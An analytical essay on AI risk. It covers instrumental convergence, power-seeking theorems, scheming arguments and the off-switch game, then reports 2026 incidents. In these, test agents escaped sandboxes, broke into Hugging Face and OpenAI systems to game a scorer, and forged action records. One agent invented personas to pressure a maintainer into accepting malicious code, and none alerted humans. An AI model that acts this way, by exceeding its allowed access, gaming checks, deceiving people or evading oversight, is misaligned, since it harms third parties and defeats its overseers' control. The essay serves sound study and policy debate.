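Bostrom's argument rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in operation, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

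*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win while it is off, so if it understands this and can act on it, its goal gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. Omohundro describes these as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

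A modest goal does not necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would keep checking if doing so had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

Bostrom also describes exceptions. A machine with access to reliable experts might have little need to become more intelligent, and one with equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding. A machine might even change its own goals to make a promise believable. These exceptions matter because the first powerful AI systems would probably have rivals and would certainly share the world with people.

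The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence leads to a wish for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argues that AI did not have to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports his later prediction that AI will surpass people in every field but remain subservient, just as the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.

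LeCun is probably right about instinct, and Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not bring human motives with it. But the argument about instrumental goals does not depend on instinct. Bostrom points out that people file their tax returns without any drive to do so, because not filing would cause trouble for their other plans. Similarly, a clever employee who doesn't want to be the boss still has reasons to avoid being fired.

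LeCun's position is stronger if developers can reliably choose an AI system's goals, because they could then choose safe ones. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think developers can't. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they agree with LeCun that today's AI is very hard to steer and that it would be crazy to let it act on its own, but they reply that companies are doing so anyway.

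### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a list of numbers that gives the value of each state. Their main theorem has several conditions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
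- The agent is optimal, meaning that it always finds the best course of action for its goal.
- It maximises its average reward over the long run, so anything it gains or loses along the way makes no difference.
- One choice leaves open a larger set of lasting outcomes than another. The larger set must contain a matching copy of the smaller one, and the outcomes must not overlap.

Under these conditions, most goals favour the choice that keeps more outcomes open. "Most" here means that if we swap the values any goal assigns to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one.

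Suppose an agent that runs a firm's lorries can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and settle permanently on any of three routes.

```
            +-- accept shutdown --> OFF
            |
   START ---+
            |                 +--> COAST ROAD
            +-- stay on ------+--> MOTORWAY
                              +--> VALLEY ROAD
```

There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and each outcome comes first in six of them. Six goals therefore favour shutdown, and the other 18 favour staying on. An agent can have any of these 18 goals without valuing survival. If its goal ranks the motorway first, for example, it stays on because it can't choose the motorway once it is off.

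Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off gets 0.5 on average, because it has only one possible outcome. An agent that stays on and can choose the best of three outcomes gets 0.75 on average, so it has more power in this sense.

The theorem is correct, but its conditions are hard to meet. Turner and colleagues stress that trained systems are rarely optimal and usually can't observe everything that matters, so the theorem does not prove that real AI systems will seek power. A later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some of the results to nearly optimal agents, but these apply to trained systems only if those systems are close to optimal.

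The count also depends on how one describes the outcomes. If the diagram listed three kinds of shutdown, with the lorries at the depot, on the road or at a customer's door, each choice would lead to three outcomes and half of all goals would favour it. The theorem also treats the swapped goals as equally important, whereas developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

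Philosophers have asked whether any version of the claim that artificial agents will tend to seek power is strong enough to support fears of a takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems are strong enough. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may have little predictive value, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If so, it is more useful for predicting the behavior of the systems people fear than that of today's systems.

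*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents have an incentive to avoid human interference whatever their goals, but concedes that they may not act on it. Whether they do depends partly on the size of the incentive, since an agent might gain only slightly from resisting shutdown and lose far more if people caught it.

### What counting goals can tell us

Some writers use a similar count to predict what training will produce. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, sets out the reasoning: only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so we should expect training to produce an incompatible goal unless we have a good reason to expect a compatible one.

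Carlsmith applies this reasoning to scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A system that honestly does what its trainers want needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be helpful would serve nearly all of them. The possible systems that do well in training therefore include more schemers than honest systems.

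Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that AI can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible ones. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to the rest, so someone counting functions would expect the network to fail, but it learned to add. The count doesn't reflect how strongly training favours some solutions over others.

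The CoinRun results support Belrose and Pope, as one reader pointed out in the comments on their essay. Countless strange goals would have fitted a set of training levels in which a few coins had moved, yet the agents mostly learned to get the coin. Another reader replied that the comparison does not hold for a system that understands it is in training. Such a system could have almost any goal and still give the right answers, so more varied examples would not reveal a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent was nowhere near able to understand that it was being trained and adjust its behavior accordingly.

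Carlsmith admits that the counting argument is not rigorous, but defends a weaker form of it. If all you know about Bob's dinner is that he ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Learning that he loves Mexican food should change your mind. Carlsmith also points out that a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, and only its circumstances change, so it does not fail to generalise in the way a network that can't add does.

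I think Belrose and Pope demonstrate that counting arguments can't establish that scheming is likely, but this doesn't establish that scheming is very unlikely. They put the chance that it will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because networks tend to learn functions for which small changes in input produce small changes in output. A schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle clue. This argument is reasonable, but they discuss it only briefly, and 0.1% is a very confident estimate. Carlsmith would also prefer evidence about what training favours to more argument about counting.

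Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to argue that an AI could acquire unintended goals. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, or most likely a mixture of many such preferences. Any of these could lead it to paint the barn, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI became much more intelligent.

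Today's AI models are helpful to most people most of the time, which seems to count against the idea that a machine might acquire goals that conflict with ours. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that a system with strange preferences could also be helpful in ordinary conditions, so unusual cases are the ones to examine. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The objection is fair if they count bad behaviour as evidence for their view and dismiss good behaviour. But unusual cases can test their view, as long as good behaviour in those cases counts against it.

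### The off-switch game

If a fixed goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, one remedy is to leave the machine unsure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is trying to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or defer to the person by proposing the action and letting them allow it or press the off switch.

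Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. The person knows which is true. The average value of each option is:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is better than acting by 4, because the person will stop the action whenever it would do harm. The off switch is useful to the robot because the person's decision to press it gives the robot information. A robot that treated shutdown as a random event would not have this reason to leave the switch alone.

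The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good, and as the person makes more mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6.8 instead of 8. If they are wrong a third of the time, it is worth 4, the same as acting at once.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Advantage of deferring | Error rate that removes the advantage |
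|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | About 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | About 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | There is no advantage to remove |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring to a person, and it prefers to bypass them if there is any chance that they will wrongly stop it. This is dangerous if the robot is wrong but reasonable if it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

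Later work supports the central result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, while the original analysis assumed particular ones. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) again find that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

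However, a robot that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also assumed that the robot could learn what the person wanted only from the person's decision about whether to switch it off. If it had another source of information, it might disable the off switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

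The larger difficulty is that the off-switch game assumes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the person. If training produced a different goal, such as running to the right, uncertainty about human wishes would give the robot no reason to defer. The game describes a good design, but developers would still need a way to ensure that training had produced it.

### The film version and the technical version

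Machines in films usually turn on people out of malice, but in the technical version of this fear, the motive may have nothing to do with people. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that an AI would not resent its instructions, and that human extinction would be a side effect of the AI pursuing something that seems pointless to us. Both versions include self-preservation, which is Skynet's motive, although an AI agent could resist shutdown without fearing death.

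Unlike most film robots, which have bodies that a hero can destroy, a software agent might run on many computers and copy itself to others. Bostrom suggests that such an agent might have little reason to protect any particular copy, since its goal could survive in another. Destroying one machine would then do little to stop it. But the agent would still need computers, electricity, and people or robots to maintain them, so if it harmed people too early it might destroy what it depended on, as Čapek's robots did.

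The technical argument includes no timescale for a takeover, though films tend to compress one into a few days of open war. An AI system might spend years gaining money, access and trust while doing useful work, but Bostrom expects the change in its behaviour to be sudden. A machine that values only the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as this helped it to calculate more digits, then turn on them as soon as it expected to do better without them.

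Audiences can usually tell that a machine in a film is dangerous from its voice, its glowing eye or its threats. A real system with the wrong goal might give no sign, since the CoinRun agent looked competent until someone moved the coin. A schemer would be even harder to detect, because it would behave well whenever it suspected a test. But an AI system would have to be very capable to hide its goal consistently, and earlier systems with similar faults would probably try to hide theirs clumsily enough for people to notice.

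## What AI systems have done when left to act alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that agents in their own tests had attacked real organisations or tried to deceive real people. In all these cases, capable agents took serious actions that nobody had asked for. It is much less clear that they had plans of their own, because they were taking tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

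### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the OpenAI test, called ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution.

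On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in internal software that other agents were also using. Others replied, and the software became an unofficial message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

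These models write out their reasoning before they act, which is how investigators can say what an agent "believed".

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the weakness. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked so they could fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and login details. In fact, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

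Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Agents then got into OpenAI's network and gained control of a research cluster before a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate. OpenAI says no customer data was affected. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what was going on.

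### What Anthropic and the UK institute found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. They therefore treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

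The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic later counted four incidents, and a wider search found no others as severe.

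The UK institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 actions, across ten runs, that were outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

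In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

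### Three explanations

The agents may have been pursuing their own goals, pursuing the result they were assigned regardless of the consequences, or doing roughly what a badly designed test encouraged. These explanations predict different behaviour, and none fits every case.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of their own | Agents abandon the task, hide from people and try to avoid being stopped | OpenAI's agents gathered access they had no clear use for and helped one another at their own expense | They rarely tried to hide from people, and some ended their own runs |
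| The result at any cost | Trouble is most common on impossible tasks and is aimed at the score | The Hugging Face attack | Some agents worked for others' scores after giving up on their own |
| An invitation from the test | The behaviour disappears once the task is possible and the limits are clear | Most of what happened at Anthropic | OpenAI's agents had been told which method to use and wrote that the attack was out of scope |

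### The case for blaming the test

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The word has stuck, however, and a U.S. Senate hearing was titled "Rogue AI". In his testimony there, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) asked for policy to be based on what AI systems had actually done.

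Mitchell's explanation fits the Anthropic incidents best. An agent that attacks a real company because its instructions say everything is simulated is acting on false information. But it should stop when it notices signs that the company is real, and Opus 4.7 did not. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said it had seen no model pursuing "a goal of its own". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning, which let them go on treating real systems as simulated, and their recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

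The same explanation works less well for OpenAI. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, says that nobody told the models not to do it. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were clearly told to use only the specified weakness and that any other approach would fail. The agents seem to have understood that this implied leaving other companies alone, although it was not quite an order to do so. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others noted that the attack was out of scope, and nearly all of them took part anyway.

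AISI's case falls in between. Nobody had told its agents to avoid contacting people, and some had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, so the set-up alone did not produce the behaviour, though the difference may be that those models were less capable.

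Models' behaviour depends heavily on the setting in which they run. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. This is the best evidence that ordinary users are unlikely to see such behaviour. But even a small rate can matter when a company runs many agents. If one agent in 20 misbehaved, a hundredfold drop would still leave 25 in a group of 50,000, and a single agent started the message board at OpenAI.

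### The case for blaming the pursuit of a score

The agents pursued a passing score. Developers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. Some commentators say that the agents followed their instructions too literally, but at OpenAI, an agent doing that would have used the specified weakness or reported that it could not.

This explains why 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues also used software to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The software labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, but the pattern would hold even if many were wrong.

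Training probably encouraged the research model to cheat. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every leading model AISI had recently tested for cheating did cheat.

Anthropic tested the cause by training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. The researchers then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another AI model simulating the outside world. The trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

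The researchers changed the training and compared the results, so this is better evidence of a cause than any of the incidents. It suggests that rewarding a model for cheating on small tasks can make it willing to do serious harm for a score. It does not show how much of the real behaviour came from such training, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, because its own products did well in it.

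### The case for ends of their own

Some of what OpenAI's agents did is hard to explain as attempts to raise their own scores. The software labelled 66 of the 100 agents as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, often without a clear plan for using them. The theory of instrumental goals predicts this, since access is useful for almost any purpose.

Some agents also risked their own tasks to help others. Some experiments on the scorer were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so "recruiters" looked for agents with little computing time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent went ahead after another asked it to accept "permadeath". A machine with a survival instinct would presumably have refused, but under the theory of instrumental goals, staying on is useful only when it serves a goal. Several of the volunteers had written that they had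 little chance of passing anyway, so they had little reason to keep running.

Their loyalty to the group probably came from training rather than from solidarity among machines. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. They resemble the game-playing agent that kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use.

An agent with secret plans would also need to hide them from people. At OpenAI, agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful forgeries. But the reasoning that investigators read was about fooling the automatic scorer, and they found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. AISI's agent is a better example of deceiving people, since it lied to a maintainer and then hid what it had done, though it did so to finish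 its task.

The agents' failure to alert anyone is more worrying. Among roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. A few agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would manipulate a person, which is known as social engineering. So the agents could apply ethical limits, but these limits rarely stopped them.

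### What the records cannot settle

All of this depends on what the agents wrote, which may differ from what caused their behaviour. Anthropic tries to avoid scoring models on their written reasoning during training, because that could teach them to hide what they are doing. It found, however, that some of its training runs had scored this reasoning by accident.

The investigation at OpenAI was also limited in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed questions did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, though the answer would have helped most in choosing between the explanations.

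It is also unclear how far the agents knew they were in the real world, and AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. If an agent thought it was deceiving an invented person, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real one. Newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or an awareness of being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would be more dangerous than its results suggest.

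On balance, the pursuit of a score explains most of what happened at OpenAI and AISI, and a faulty test explains most of what happened at Anthropic. This is still worrying, because an agent that keeps steering towards a passing score by means its makers have ruled out already has a goal that nobody chose, as researchers use the word "goal". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as "mostly prosaic". Even a prosaic cause can have serious effects, though, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a warning shot.

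Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, thinks the behaviour will be hard to remove. He told Stokel-Walker that several developers have the same problem despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" to solve it. He also said the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

### Whether alarm is good for business

Some people doubt the companies' motives for publishing these stories. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, which investors can take to mean that the models are powerful. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and needed money. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the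 incidents were a publicity stunt.

A publicity stunt is unlikely. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and it found similar conduct in models from two rival companies. Its job gives it some interest in finding dangers, but it was reporting an embarrassing lapse in its own monitoring. The investigators from METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they had to agree the scope of their work with the company, and it could remove confidential details from their report.

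Thickstun's point about investors can be true even if the disclosures are completely accurate. An agent that can break into a well-defended company can presumably also do other difficult work, and investors may notice that more than the danger. The objection is a good reason to discount how the companies characterize the attacks and to prefer outside evidence, but it is not a reason to dismiss the attacks themselves.

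### Which fears the incidents bear on

The incidents are direct evidence for the fear of losing control. For weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, so it could not correct or stop them. Once staff noticed, they could shut the agents down, and AISI did so within an hour. On the scale that grades loss of control by severity and persistence, these cases are closer to a "deviation" than to anything permanent. They might have been worse if the agents had been running a service that people relied on too heavily to switch off.

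They also give some support to the fear of dependence. The records at OpenAI were too long for Wijk and colleagues to read unaided in the time they had, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They had to rely on it even though they caught it making mistakes, noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

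The incidents provide partial evidence for fears of takeover. The agents were highly capable and, in the settings where they misbehaved, tended to use their abilities against their operators' wishes. But they showed no sign of seeking power over humanity, and they gathered access mostly to cheat on an exam. The incidents provide almost no evidence about replacement or subordination, except that an employer might value the same persistence in an agent doing a job.

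## What the fears lead people, governments and companies to do

Workers who learn that their job is at greater risk of automation than they thought tend to want more help from the state and to view unions more favorably, but they don't become more interested in retraining. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) tested this on 4,284 American workers in the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

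### Workers and unions

Golin and Rauh first asked people how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. Half of the workers then received no further information. The others saw their estimate beside a risk figure for their occupation, which could be higher or lower than they had feared. The figure was the average guess of workers in that occupation in a 2020 survey, but some people read that it came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. The stated source made no clear difference.

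Among workers who saw no figure, those with no fear of losing their job favoured an average income tax below 15%, while those certain of losing it favoured about a third, a gap of more than 18 percentage points. In the experiment, workers shown a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate favoured a rate only about 4 points higher. Most of the gap therefore probably has causes other than fear. For example, people who find it hard to adapt may both fear automation and want a larger welfare state. But seeing one number may also change a person's outlook less than years of worry would.

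The same bad news raised workers' stated chance of joining or staying in a union by 9.3 points and made them want a larger universal basic income. It had no measurable effect on plans to retrain or change occupation. It moved people slightly to the left but did not significantly change an overall measure of populist attitudes, which included distrust of experts and elites. There was some sign that it made people less likely to vote. People stated these intentions within minutes of reading the figure and may not have acted on them.

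Norbert Wiener warned the president of the United Auto Workers (UAW) in 1949, and the union is now making a demand close to one that Wiener suggested. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* reports that the union's current president, Shawn Fain, objects less to the technology than to who benefits from it. The union wants workers to share in the gains from automation, and it wants guarantees that automation won't simply mean fewer jobs. Car makers reply that they need robots to compete, particularly with Chinese manufacturers, and that productive factories protect investment.

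General Motors has about 50 robots working alongside people at a Detroit plant and recently laid off more than 1,000 workers. The layoffs concerned electric vehicle production, so they don't show that the robots replaced anyone, but they help explain why the union wants a guarantee.

Dockworkers and actors have won more specific terms. The contract that dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025 bans fully automated equipment. Employers must also agree staffing levels with the union before they bring in partly automated machines. The 2023 film and television contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, let studios make digital replicas of actors only if the actors consented. A studio that used a replica made during a production had to pay the actor for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.

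The actors' contract protects income and gives each actor a veto, whereas the dockworkers' contract keeps people doing the work. If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, the dockworkers' approach has an extra advantage, because employers still need people who could go on strike. It also preserves skills, which reduces dependence on machines. But ports may give up cheaper or safer ways of working, and customers may pay more as a result.

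### Voters

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop developing powerful AI systems, at least for now. Given four options in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety.

Support for a pause looks much higher when pollsters ask about it directly. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The surveys were almost a year apart and described the pause differently, but the answer options probably explain much of the gap, as with questions about the fears themselves.

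Most respondents also preferred caution when the question mentioned a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China.

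A slowdown would appeal both to someone worried about their job and to someone worried about extinction, so it is unclear from these answers which fear is behind them. The answers put voters at odds with President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. According to Fortune, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important.

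### What laws require

Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to plan for dangers, report them and let people intervene. They do not set how fast companies may develop AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human control of AI in "high-risk" uses such as hiring, managing workers and running critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers of the most advanced models.

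| Measure | When it applies | What a developer must do | Fear it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand, override and stop it | Subordination, and loss of control of a single system |
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Loss of control and takeover |
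| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Loss of control and takeover |

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Under it, the people overseeing a system should be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency that misled the radiologists. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to addressing dependence. None of them requires a company to keep staff who could do the work without the machine or protects anyone from being replaced.

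SB 53 is the most explicit about loss of control. A developer's plan must cover its internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. This matters because the agents in the summer's incidents were running inside companies' own tests. However, the law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have qualified on that ground, since it hurt nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk, and it might apply to some future cases.

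The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, the White House published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 30 September, Quinnipiac reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

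### Companies that want to slow down together

Several AI companies slowed their work in 2026, at first in response to incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents escaped a secure test environment a second time, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Anthropic also slowed its work temporarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

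A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would let everyone slow down together. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to push firms into replacing people also acts on the companies that make the AI.

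Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that rivals who agree to slow down give customers less for their money, which competition law forbids. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety. They cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

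Both sides appeal to the fear of losing control. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determine its safety. His concern about self-serving agreements is reasonable, but a company acting alone faces the problem that the employees described. Amodei had acknowledged the legal difficulty in September and suggested that the government mediate talks between companies, or at least permit them. A law that applied to every company would avoid the legal difficulty, because no company would need an agreement with a rival.

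### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

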